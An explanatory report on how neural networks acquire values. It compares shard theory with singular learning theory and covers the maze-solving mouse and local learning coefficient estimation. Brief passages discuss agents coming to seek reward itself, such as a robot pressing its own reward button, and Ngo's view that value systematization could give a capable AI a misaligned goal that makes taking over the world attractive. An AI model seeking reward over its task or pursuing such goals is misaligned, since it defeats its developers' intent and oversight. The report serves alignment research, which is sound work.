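# Do neural networks acquire values in discrete stages or by gradual reinforcement?

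## What counts as a value, a stage and a gradual change in a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the output is useful. Along the way, many networks pick up something that looks like values, usually without anyone writing it in by hand. For example, an agent in a maze may head for one kind of object and ignore the others, or a chatbot may favor one side when someone asks about immigration.

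In this report, a value is a lasting influence inside a network that steers its choices towards some outcomes. Researchers disagree about whether values form in distinct stages, with bursts of reorganisation in between, or are the accumulated result of each reward slightly strengthening the habits that led to it. It is hard to tell which account is right, partly because studies use the words "value", "stage" and "gradual" for quite different measurements.

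### How training changes a network

Training needs a score. For most networks the score is a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high wherever it gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Calculus then supplies the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance the other way,

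$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. In practice the computer estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and repeats the procedure many thousands of times. Developers save copies of the weights as they go, which they call checkpoints, and most of the evidence about how values form comes from comparing those copies.

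Reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody can supply the right output but somebody (or some program) can score the result. The weights now hold a policy, i.e. a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent acts, a reward arrives or doesn't, and the update makes actions that came before reward more likely in similar situations. In REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) used in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, the weights move in the direction

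$$\nabla_w R(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_{\geq t}\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid o_{t-1})\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the expected reward, $\pi_w(a_t \mid o_{t-1})$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ after observation $o_{t-1}$, and $r_{\geq t}$ is the reward that the agent collects from that moment on. The gradient of the logarithm points towards weights that make the action more likely, and the reward multiplies this gradient. Doubling the reward that follows an action therefore doubles the action's contribution to the update, and an action followed by no reward contributes nothing. Reward appears in the formula only as this multiplier, so the formula does not require the network to contain any representation of reward. Shard theorists rely heavily on this fact.

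Modern language models go through both kinds of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented a complete recipe in *Olmo 3*, their report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI:

- Pretraining: next-token prediction on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter rounds of the same kind follow, one of 100 billion tokens weighted towards maths, code and question answering, and one on long documents.
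- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the model learns to reproduce example answers.
- Preference optimisation: the model learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks, many of them with answers that a program can check.

Some developers do preference optimisation by training a separate reward model on the pairs and then running reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used in Olmo 3, trains the model on the pairs directly. The sequence of training stages also varies. One Olmo 3 variant goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the version for ordinary chat goes through SFT twice, first on worked reasoning and then on instructions, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the family's energy use.

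Developers also call parts of the training recipe, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), "stages", which can be confusing. If a model's behaviour shifts abruptly when SFT begins, the obvious explanation is the change in data and objective. The interesting claim about stages is about abrupt changes that occur while both stay the same.

### Where the two accounts came from

Shard theory began as an account of human values, developed mainly by Quintin Pope, a PhD student in computer science, and Alex Turner, a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. In July 2022 Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) started *Shard Theory*, a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong. CHAI's short notice *The Shard Theory of Human Values* gives the example of seeing a friend smile. Your brain's reward circuitry fires and strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to visit.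 After enough repetitions you have a "friendship-shard", which influences your decisions when the friend is nearby. Turner applied the idea to artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a post in the series, with the slogan "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

A year later, in July 2023, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues) proposed understanding the structure inside a network by watching it form, as a biologist might study an embryo. This approach, called developmental interpretability, takes its mathematics from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are such models, and the theory predicts that they move suddenly between qualitatively different solutions as data accumulates.

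Both camps accept that gradient descent produces a network's values, but they disagree about whether those values develop gradually or in stages. Suppose somebody stops a training run 10% early. If values are accumulated reinforcement, the network should have roughly the values it would have had anyway, though some might be a bit weaker. If values come in stages, the run might stop just before a transition, and the network might have a different goal. This contrast is starker than the actual disagreement, because shard theory is mostly about what reward strengthens, while developmental interpretability is mostly about when changes cluster, so both could be right about the same run.

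### Goals, stances and concepts

For an agent in a small simulated world, "value" usually means the goal it pursues, which researchers infer from where it goes. Elliott and colleagues did this with a simulated mouse and a piece of cheese. But one path fits many goals. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner make identical moves, and only a test with the cheese elsewhere can tell them apart.

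For chatbots, "value" often means a stance. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked language models 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during post-training, the training that follows pretraining. They collected five answers to each question and had GPT-4o estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. A model's value on immigration is then the average probability of each stance across its answers on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and found 92% agreement, so the measurement seems sound. However, the study measured only what the models wrote and gave them no decisions to make.

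To test for moral concepts, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, fed a model pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", recorded its activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it reads), and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. If the probe succeeds on new pairs, the distinction is present in the network. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found such distinctions for five kinds of moral content in all seven base models, before any SFT or preference optimisation. This is good evidence of moral knowledge but much weaker evidence of values in the steering sense, because a model that has to predict a villain's next line needs the concept of betrayal as much as a model that condemns it.

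These measurements can apparently differ widely. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes on the activations separated the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts backwards. On average, post-training made the answers worse. It had the opposite effect when the task was to judge the truth of negated statements. Probes were at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models failed to use the information when they answered, and post-training fixed that. Neither task is a moral one, so extending these results to values is an inference, though there is no obvious reason why moral concepts would differ.

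The stance a model expresses is also an unreliable guide to how it acts. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the values that ten models declared on a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values implied by their choices in realistic dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for humans. Some of this gap comes from how researchers ask the questions. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models answer "neutral" to abstract questions brought their stated values substantially closer to their forced choices in scenarios, whereas letting them stay neutral in the scenarios pushed the correlation to around zero or below. Training method may matter too. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), which tests models that have authority to make purchases, cites a finding by Kutasov and colleagues that alignment from standard chat-based training held up poorly outside chat, while fine-tuning on synthetic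 documents improved behaviour both in chat and in agents.

How quickly a network learns a concept doesn't by itself show whether it acquires the related value in a discrete stage or gradually. Suppose a probe for betrayal goes from useless to excellent within a few hundred updates of pretraining. The network then learned a distinction quickly, but it takes a separate measurement to find out whether it came to *care* about betrayal quickly, slowly or not at all.

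### Behaviour, structure and the Bayesian ideal

"Stage" is also ambiguous. It can refer to behaviour, where the network acts in much the same way for a while and then changes fast, or to internal structure, where a new mechanism forms or an old one dissolves. In singular learning theory, it refers to a change in an idealised Bayesian learner, which needn't happen in any actual network. Instead of holding one setting of the weights, this learner spreads probability over all possible settings and revises that distribution (the posterior) as data comes in. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguished dynamical transitions, which are rapid changes in a real training run, from Bayesian phase transitions, in which the posterior jumps from one region of weights to another. They conjectured that a Bayesian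 transition underlies each dynamical one. Elliott and colleagues still list the exact relation between the two as an open problem.

An invented example shows how the senses differ. A mouse trains on a small grid where the cheese is in the top-left corner in nine episodes out of ten and in a random place in the tenth. At first the mouse always runs to the corner. One component of the network produces a pull towards the corner with a fixed strength of 1, another produces a weaker pull towards the cheese, and the mouse follows the stronger pull.

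- **Behaviour jumps, structure doesn't.** The pull towards the cheese starts at zero and grows by 0.01 every hundred updates. Just after update 10,000 it overtakes the other pull, and the mouse switches from always choosing the corner to always choosing the cheese. Inside are the same two components as before, one of them a hair stronger.
- **Structure changes, behaviour doesn't.** Around update 3,000, scattered fragments of cheese-detecting machinery merge into a single compact detector, while the pull that they produce stays at 0.3. The mouse still runs to the corner, and no test of its behaviour would show that anything had happened.
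- **The posterior jumps, the mouse doesn't.** Give a Bayesian learner the records of many mice that wandered at random. "Go to the corner" is the simpler rule and has a head start, but every episode with the cheese elsewhere counts against it, and after, say, 500 episodes most of the probability sits on "go to the cheese". The real mouse may still be running to the corner after 50,000. Since it always goes there, it hardly ever touches cheese anywhere else, no reward follows, and REINFORCE has nothing to strengthen.

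A mild form of the second case occurs in real training. In every run by Elliott and colleagues, the solution's estimated complexity drifted downwards late in training while the policy barely changed.

Researchers also define these terms differently. Elliott and colleagues call the flat periods phases and the fast periods between them transitions. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, track the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a solution is, and place their boundaries at the brief pauses in that curve, so their stages are the periods of change. They look separately for shifts in structure and behaviour, and most of their stages coincide with some of these shifts. This report uses "stage" to mean a period of rough stability with faster change at its edges, so their results have to be restated in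 those terms.

### Gradual on which scale?

Each update moves the weights only slightly, so all training is gradual at a fine enough resolution, and nearly any change looks abrupt at a coarse enough one. The argument has to be about scales in between, where how abrupt a change looks depends heavily on the time axis. In a run of a million updates, an ability that appears between updates 1,000 and 2,000 spans 0.1% of a linear axis and looks instantaneous. On a logarithmic axis that starts at update 1, the same change spans about 5%, as does a change that lasts from update 100,000 to update 200,000. Hoogland and colleagues locate their stage boundaries on logarithmic time, which is a reasonable choice because early training moves so much faster than late training, though not the only one.

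Bhatia and colleagues instead measure time as a fraction of one training period. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on real user conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, and most of that rise happened within 9% of the run. This is fast relative to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it would look like a vertical line on a plot of the model's whole training, which includes trillions of tokens of pretraining. But they saved a checkpoint only every 500 updates, so the rise may have been smooth between checkpoints.

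A metric can make gradual change look sudden, or show gradual change where there is little. Suppose a mouse needs ten correct moves in a row to reach the cheese, and its chance of getting each move right climbs steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. Its chance of reaching the cheese then goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a breakthrough. Reblitz-Richardson encountered both problems with moral probes. Accuracy averaged about 95% by update 4,000 and then stayed flat through update 36,000, which could have hidden further gradual change. A second measure, the amount of random noise in the activations needed to break the probe, kept changing to the end. But activations in deeper layers are much larger, so a fixed amount of noise disturbs them less, and most of the late change disappeared after a correction for scale.

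Researchers who claim that a value appeared suddenly therefore need to state what they measured, on which time axis, how far apart the checkpoints were, and how fast the same quantity was changing before and after. They also need more than one run, because networks that start from different random seeds can learn the same thing at different times. When that happens, averaging their curves turns sharp jumps into a gentle slope.

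## How does shard theory say that reward builds values?

Pope and Turner explain the mechanism with the example of a baby and a pouch of juice. The baby starts with some inborn reflexes and a cortex whose fine wiring is close to random, so most of its movements achieve nothing. Then, by luck, it grabs a pouch and some juice reaches its mouth.

1. Sugar on the tongue sets off a reward circuit that the genome wired in advance. The circuit responds to sugar and has no concept of a pouch.
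2. The reward triggers credit assignment, the process that decides which computations to strengthen. It picks out those that were active just before the juice arrived, such as the ones that recognised the pouch and moved the hand.
3. The baby now has a slightly stronger reflex: when a pouch is in front of it, it tends to grab. With no pouch in view, nothing has changed.
4. Other behaviour attaches itself to the reflex. Turning around or crawling towards a pouch puts the baby in a position to grab, so these movements also end in juice, and credit assignment strengthens them.
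5. Meanwhile the brain is learning to predict its own senses, which gives the baby a model of the world, including where pouches are when it can't see them. The juice-related computations begin to influence planning. If a thought of juice at the right moment leads to a plan that ends in juice, the baby will have that thought more readily next time.

By this point the baby can get juice in ways it never has before, such as by looking in another room. Shard theorists say it has a juice-shard, which they count as a value. In CHAI's summary, values are influences on decision-making that reinforcement events form and certain contexts activate. Under this definition, the baby needn't endorse its love of juice or even know about it. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the same forum, objected that "value" usually suggests something an agent wouldn't want to change about itself, and that many shards don't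 fit that description.

Credit assignment may not have to be very precise. David Udell, who wrote an overview of the theory with feedback from Pope and colleagues, suggests that the brain might strengthen everything that ran in the last 30 seconds, minus whatever was running just before. This crude rule would also strengthen things that didn't help, such as a random twitch on the way to the juice. But twitches don't reliably lead to juice, so they never become more than minor tics, while anything that reliably goes along with juice keeps getting stronger. Udell therefore expects a simple learner to pick up nearly every stand-in for reward that it can represent and that helped it during training.

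### Why the agent need not want reward

Credit assignment strengthened thoughts about pouches because the baby was having those thoughts. It would have strengthened a desire for reward itself only if the baby had already been thinking about reward. This is the central argument of Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, which defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, such as one that would rather have the reward for eating pizza than the pizza itself.

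Turner's example is a robot that puts away trash. A person presses a button after each success, and each press triggers an update that strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and grabbing trash. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does and could press it itself. The update would then make it press the button more often. But nothing in the robot's history has made it care about updates. If it cares about putting away trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that neglects trash.

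Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for wanting reward. This is a reply to the objection that training selects for whatever gets high reward, and so for agents that want it. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours "reach red things" exactly as much as "get reward". Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. Turner seems right that we can't tell from selection alone which of the matching goals a network will learn. But this doesn't make reward-seeking unlikely. For that, Turner relies on a guess that an agent will come to care about something like trash before it is able to care about reward.

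Turner points out that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to the best possible policy for a given reward require the agent to try everything. If taking drugs on the other side of the world gave enormous reward, an algorithm that met this condition would eventually send you there. Real agents don't explore like that, and one that did would soon kill itself, so the theorems don't settle what real agents will learn.

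Turner concedes that he expects capable agents to have some weaker, secondary desire for reward. He also concedes that an agent that hits the reward button early, while exploring, could learn to seek it, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what it does. Finally, he grants that if training covers many tasks, from mazes to sonnets, each task strengthens its own routines, but all of them could strengthen reward-seeking. This last concession matters more now than in 2022 because developers train language models by reinforcement on a huge variety of tasks.

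The argument is also limited to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust the policy from sampled rewards without learning a model of the environment to plan with. Gwern Branwen argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, in an exchange that led another forum user to ask *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The usual example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that searches ahead for moves likely to win. Gwern regards model-free learning as the fallback for when no smarter method is available. If that is right, Turner's argument could apply less and less as algorithms improve.

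### What carries over to artificial networks

For an artificial agent, some of this account describes the update rule. REINFORCE, for instance, works without any representation of reward in the network. The method also makes learning depend on context, because an update makes an action more likely after a particular observation, and the change spreads to other observations only as far as the network processes them similarly.

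The claim that reward strengthens the *computations* that led to it is shakier. Turner's essay made this claim, but in November 2022 he withdrew it as not true in general, and he now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. To see the problem, suppose one component of a network pushes a mouse to the left, a weaker one pushes it right, and the mouse goes left and finds cheese. The gradient makes "left" more likely, partly by strengthening the first component and partly by weakening the second. It can also bring in weights that played little part in the decision. So the juice-pouch story, in which the thoughts that led to the reward gain strength, is only a rough picture of what happens in a network.

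Other parts of the theory rest mainly on the analogy with the brain. The baby learns to plan because it is constantly predicting what it will sense, and Udell thinks that any very intelligent agent needs extra training like this, since reward alone is too sparse a signal. Many simple reinforcement learning agents don't get it. Language models get a great deal, but almost all of it comes before the first reward, whereas the baby learns about juice and learns to want it at the same time. Turner wrote that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had "not yet tried to analyze". The original theory therefore explains little about how reinforcement learning changes a chatbot's values, although Turner does think that a loss shapes a network's cognition in much the same way as a reward.

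### How gradual does it have to be?

Shard theory claims that values accumulate through many separate updates, each of which builds on what is already there. It says less than one might expect about the pace of this growth. Udell writes of "continuous, broadening values" and says that success at alignment is "substantially continuous", but neither phrase describes a rate. In context, the first means that a shard comes to cover more and more situations, and the second that an AI could end up with some human values among many others. The growth needn't be steady, because a shard that steers the agent towards reward brings about more of the events that strengthen it, so its growth can accelerate.

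The theory has clearer implications for what training leaves behind:

- Early heuristics should persist. Turner suspects that networks learn most easily along lines they have already laid down. If you already run away from wolves and then a bear frightens you, a small change gives you "run away from large furry animals". The old habit survives inside the new one.
- The order of experience should matter. An agent's current habits decide which situations it gets into, and so which rewards it can receive later. Two agents with the same reward function could end up with different values because one of them happened to find the cheese first and the other the corner.
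- Many partial values should coexist. Training tasks come in mixtures, lots of things go along with reward, and no update forces the network to choose one of them. A value that loses out too often may wither, but others can survive by being active in different situations.

A sudden change in behaviour wouldn't contradict shard theory. But it would be hard to reconcile the theory with a network whose early goal vanished completely at a transition and whose new goal was the same whatever the order of training, even if its behaviour had changed smoothly.

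### When values bargain or merge

The theory allows for faster change once an agent can plan and can predict what its own training will do to it. Udell gives the example of somebody who turns down a place at a top law school, even though it leads to a well-paid career and the money would be useful, because they dislike their own egotistical streak and expect the school to make it worse. Similarly, most people avoid heroin because they know how rewarding it would be and don't want to become someone who cares about little else. Udell describes this as shards negotiating. More literally, the computations that favour other outcomes count against any plan that would strengthen a competing shard. This requires no new reward, so a person who foresees the consequences can change course in an afternoon, and an agent that has just learned to foresee them might appear to change its values suddenly.

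Udell goes further, suggesting that capable shards might settle on a common policy that suits each of them in the situations it covers. Its implications elsewhere would be undetermined, much as a moral theory can match all our intuitions about familiar cases but lead to strange conclusions about unfamiliar ones.

Ruthenis thinks the process goes much further. *Value Formation* describes an agent that develops from a bundle of heuristics into a superintelligent optimiser. At first each heuristic has its own knowledge, so one circuit recognises cats and another mice. Pooling this knowledge gives better predictions, so training builds a shared model of the world and eventually a general-purpose planner. The planner can't read the heuristics directly and has to work out what they are for. For example, you might feel alarmed whenever you hear crunching noises in a forest at night, and conclude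 on reflection that you want to avoid ambush. Together with other urges, this suggests that you want to avoid death. The planner keeps inferring broader goals in this way until one overall goal has absorbed the rest. By then it pursues what it takes the heuristics to be for, and can overrule the heuristics themselves.

Turner agreed with parts of this argument but rejected its conclusion. He saw no reason for heuristics to lose control to the planner, since planning probably develops as something that heuristics use. He thought that broad shards such as "go home" or "make people happy" already work in new surroundings without anything to unify them. He also thought that Ruthenis relied too much on what training would favour overall and too little on what it would do step by step, and he asked what merging would even mean for an agent with one shard for diamonds and another for ice cream.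 Ruthenis conceded that those two might never merge, and said that the agent would instead work out an exchange rate between them and pursue the weighted sum. But he still argued that training in varied environments should push towards a unified goal close to the reward function, because an agent with such a goal could rebuild any heuristic it needed and would cope better with unfamiliar environments.

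Turner has the stronger argument about mechanism, because small updates won't necessarily lead to a design just because it would score well. Ruthenis himself said that no gradient points towards representing the reward function, and he needed a roundabout story in which the agent infers its purpose from its own habits. Still, neither of them had experimental evidence.

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a more modest form of unification, in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. Someone who starts with separate rules against lying, stealing and breaking promises might come to see all three as instances of respecting other people. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for a highly capable AI to acquire a broad, misaligned goal that would make taking over the world attractive.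 One reader asked why an agent would bother, when people constantly manage by acting on whichever feeling is stronger at the moment. Ngo's answer assumes the agent has some reason to tidy up its own thinking, which is plausible for a reflective agent but much less so for a mouse in a maze.

Systematization is the part of shard theory closest to a theory of stages. Replacing many special cases with one simple rule would change internal structure, and it could happen quickly. But the definition of systematization fits a gradual change equally well, in which a general rule slowly covers more cases while the old ones fade.

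### The maze-solving mouse

The best-known evidence for shards in a real network comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). Turner, who supervised the project, later said that the team had looked for shards and that he thought they had found them. The network has 3.5 million weights and controls a simulated mouse. Another group had trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

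The researchers ran the mouse through about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They then predicted its choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", which removes a bit over a third of the errors. So the choice depends on the situation, but these distances leave a good deal of it unexplained.

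Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers controlled for path length, which is more telling than the overall accuracy. Because the mouse can't walk through walls, an agent that efficiently weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it would consider only the path. The mouse's behavior fits a heuristic that responds to cheese nearby in the image. The pattern mostly held across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions.

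Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 grids called channels. In 11 of them, the active spot followed the cheese around the maze. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze that had its cheese in a different place, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. They could often send the mouse to a spot they chose, though not to every spot, by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other parts that track the cheese, which they hadn't found.

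They also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner drew the mouse there when added but had no effect when subtracted. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects, which suggests that cheese-seeking and corner-seeking are at least partly separate.

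A channel that tracks cheese may not be a motivation, however. As a reader of the project's results pointed out, it could just as well be the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, and changing that belief would send the mouse to the wrong place whether it had one goal or ten. The edits therefore show that the network uses a representation of the cheese's location, and the evidence for several goals has to come from the mouse's behaviour and from the separate effects of the two vectors. Turner argues that the mouse didn't just learn "go to the corner", because a mouse that only went to the corner region would often stop short of the cheese and miss the reward. In his view, no goal that simple explains both its success in training and its later mistakes, so it must have learned several goals, each stronger in some places than in others. That seems reasonable, though a single goal with a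 badly learned rule for finding the target could look rather similar.

Later work complicates this picture. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, which examined how far the cheese's pull extends in a network of this kind, notes that there is still no agreed definition of a shard in terms of a network's mechanisms. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended the maze work to an agent with several targets to collect. That agent chose between targets by spatial gating, in which strongly negative activations mark the regions of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects what is there. It did not develop a specialised channel for each target. Several goals can evidently share the same machinery, so researchers are unlikely to find a separate component for each shard.

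We can't infer from these results how the mouse acquired its goals. Mini and colleagues studied only the final weights of a network they had not trained, and very different training histories could have produced those weights. The attractions to cheese and to the corner may have grown slowly together. The mouse may have run to the corner for most of its training and begun to notice cheese within a few thousand updates near the end. Or it may have learned about cheese early and picked up the corner later as a shortcut. In each case, the final network would contain the same 11 channels and make the same choices at the fork. Its representation of the cheese is spread over many channels, but this doesn't show that the representation formed gradually, because a redundant mechanism can form quickly. To tell the histories apart, researchers would have to run the same tests on checkpoints from throughout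 training.

### Inherited values and falsifiability

The most detailed criticism came from Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, in October 2022. He read shard theory as a blank-slate theory, in which genes supply a few crude rewards and experience does everything else. He argued that this contradicts decades of research on heritability, the share of the variation between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. A review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 49%, and the figure for political values is about 40%. Heritability also tends to rise with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thought shard theory implied that heritability would fall as people gained experience.

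Pope replied that he had guessed a heritability of about 50% for any trait, including values. He wrote that reward circuits can differ between people and keep working throughout life, so genes can continue to shape values. He compared this to an artificial agent, which acts at random at first and increasingly reflects its reward function as training proceeds. On this view, heritability should rise with age. The reply deals well with the statistics, but it also means that heritability figures can hardly count against the theory, since Pope thought the theory ruled out only extreme genetic determinism.

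The disagreement about mechanism is harder to resolve. Pope and Turner argue that the genome can't directly make people fear death, because people learn the concept of death and the genome can't encode in advance where in the brain it will form. Miller objected that, by the same reasoning, evolution couldn't build a retina or a spine. Pope answered that the argument is only about how a hardwired circuit can connect to a *learned* concept, which does seem to be a special difficulty. Turner added that the mechanism doesn't depend on a mostly blank cortex, but that he would trust it less if the brain turned out to have a lot of innate structure.

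Twin studies matter much less for artificial networks, because their initial weights really are random. But a similar worry applies to language models, which start reinforcement learning with concepts, habits and perhaps some values already learned from billions of pages of human writing. Reward then builds on what they have learned. Children, too, learn much of what they care about by imitating and listening to other people, and an account based on juice and sugar leaves most of this out.

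Udell describes a problem within shard theory. As people grow older, they get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without fresh punishment. If a primitive, hardwired circuit assigns the credit, credit assignment shouldn't improve as people grow wiser. He tentatively suggests that shards influence what the brain trains itself to predict, but admits that this explanation is incomplete.

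Another complaint is that the theory is hard to falsify. When a reader asked for testable predictions, Turner answered that the best way to refute it is to disprove its assumptions. If the brain does not use reinforcement learning, or if evolution built most of the mind as specialised modules, the theory would fail or explain little. Direct experiments on people are difficult, he said, because a person's shards depend sensitively on their whole history of reinforcement, and the right history could produce almost any set of values. He does think that some observations would count against the theory. People obey cruel orders from a man in a lab coat, presumably because authority figures were around when they learned to defer, so a shard theorist would be surprised if people became equally obedient around chihuahuas.

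This is a fair answer for humans, but it doesn't transfer to artificial agents that are built to use reinforcement learning. For these agents, the theory has to prove useful by predicting values from training histories, which researchers can control completely. Udell promised to register predictions in advance, but wrote that the attempt was "probably not going to pan out". In a good test, researchers would keep the rewards the same, change only the order in which agents encounter them, and predict beforehand which values each agent will end up with. Even a correct prediction wouldn't show whether the values had formed gradually or in a jump.

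## Why does singular learning theory predict that learning comes in stages?

Singular learning theory describes the pace of learning in more detail than shard theory does, at least for an idealised learner. It predicts stages, starting from the fact that many different weight settings can produce the same behaviour.

### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which different parameters always give different predictions. A straight line fitted to data is regular, because changing its slope or height always gives a different line. Neural networks aren't regular, and statisticians call such models singular. In a common type of network, for example, you can double the weights leading into a neuron and halve the weights leading out without changing the output.

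Rescaling alone wouldn't matter much, because every solution allows it. But solutions differ in how much freedom of this kind they leave, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet explained in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Suppose a network solves a task with half of its neurons and sets the outgoing weights of the rest to zero. The incoming weights of the idle neurons can then take any value. A solution that uses every neuron doesn't have this freedom. The technical term for such freedom is degeneracy.

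### Measuring complexity by volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC) turns degeneracy into a number. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by volume. Take a setting of the weights where the loss has a local minimum, and collect all the nearby settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Call the volume of this set $V(\epsilon)$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and the LLC, written $\lambda$, says how fast:

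$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant. (Some solutions need an extra factor, a power of $-\log \epsilon$, but it matters much less.)

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that each depend on two weights. The loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is a round bowl. Its low-loss settings form a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ is zero whenever either weight is zero, which leaves much more room near the minimum, and $\lambda = 1/4$. If you cut $\epsilon$ to a sixteenth, the volume of low-loss settings also falls to a sixteenth for the first loss, but only halves for the second. You can also read $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits of information it takes to halve an already small error.

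In a regular model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is always $d/2$. In a singular model it can be lower, and it varies between solutions. Sometimes we can find it by counting the directions in parameter space that affect the loss. Chen and colleagues studied a toy network with 18 parameters that compresses six features into two dimensions. Its best solution arranges six weight vectors as a regular hexagon. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, so only 17 directions count, and $\lambda$ is half of that, 8.5. A pentagon leaves out one feature, which frees three more parameters and lowers $\lambda$ to 7. The pentagon is therefore simpler, but it has a higher loss, about 0.069 compared with 0.048 for the hexagon.

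"Simple" here means simple for a particular network, which may not match what people find simple. Lau and colleagues built a model with a single weight that blends two functions, the identity function and a random lookup table. Because of how the weight enters the formula, the lookup table has the lower LLC, 1/16 compared with 1/2 for the identity function. They suspect that this mismatch is less severe in real networks, whose weights work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made programs, but this is only a conjecture. We therefore can't assume that "be honest" has a low LLC because it is short in English.

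### Estimating the LLC of a checkpoint

Exact values are known for only a few kinds of model, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. The method of Lau and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Start from the weights of a checkpoint.
2. Take many small steps. Each combines a move down the gradient, some random noise, and a pull back towards the checkpoint.
3. Discard the early steps, until the loss has stopped climbing.
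4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the checkpoint's own loss, and multiply by $n/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and the logarithm is natural.

If the solution is simple, moving to nearby weights barely raises the loss, and the estimate is low. Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks because theorists have worked out the true values for them. These networks have many layers but can only compute linear functions. The estimates were accurate in networks of up to 100 million weights.

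The estimate can still be wrong for several reasons. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler doesn't explore enough and the estimate comes out too low. If the steps are too large, the estimate can diverge. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too strong, it obscures the shape of the loss. If it is too weak, the sampler can move to a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. This is a particular risk in the middle of training, when a checkpoint may not be near a minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) addresses two further sources of error: noise in the measured loss and not knowing the lowest loss in the basin.

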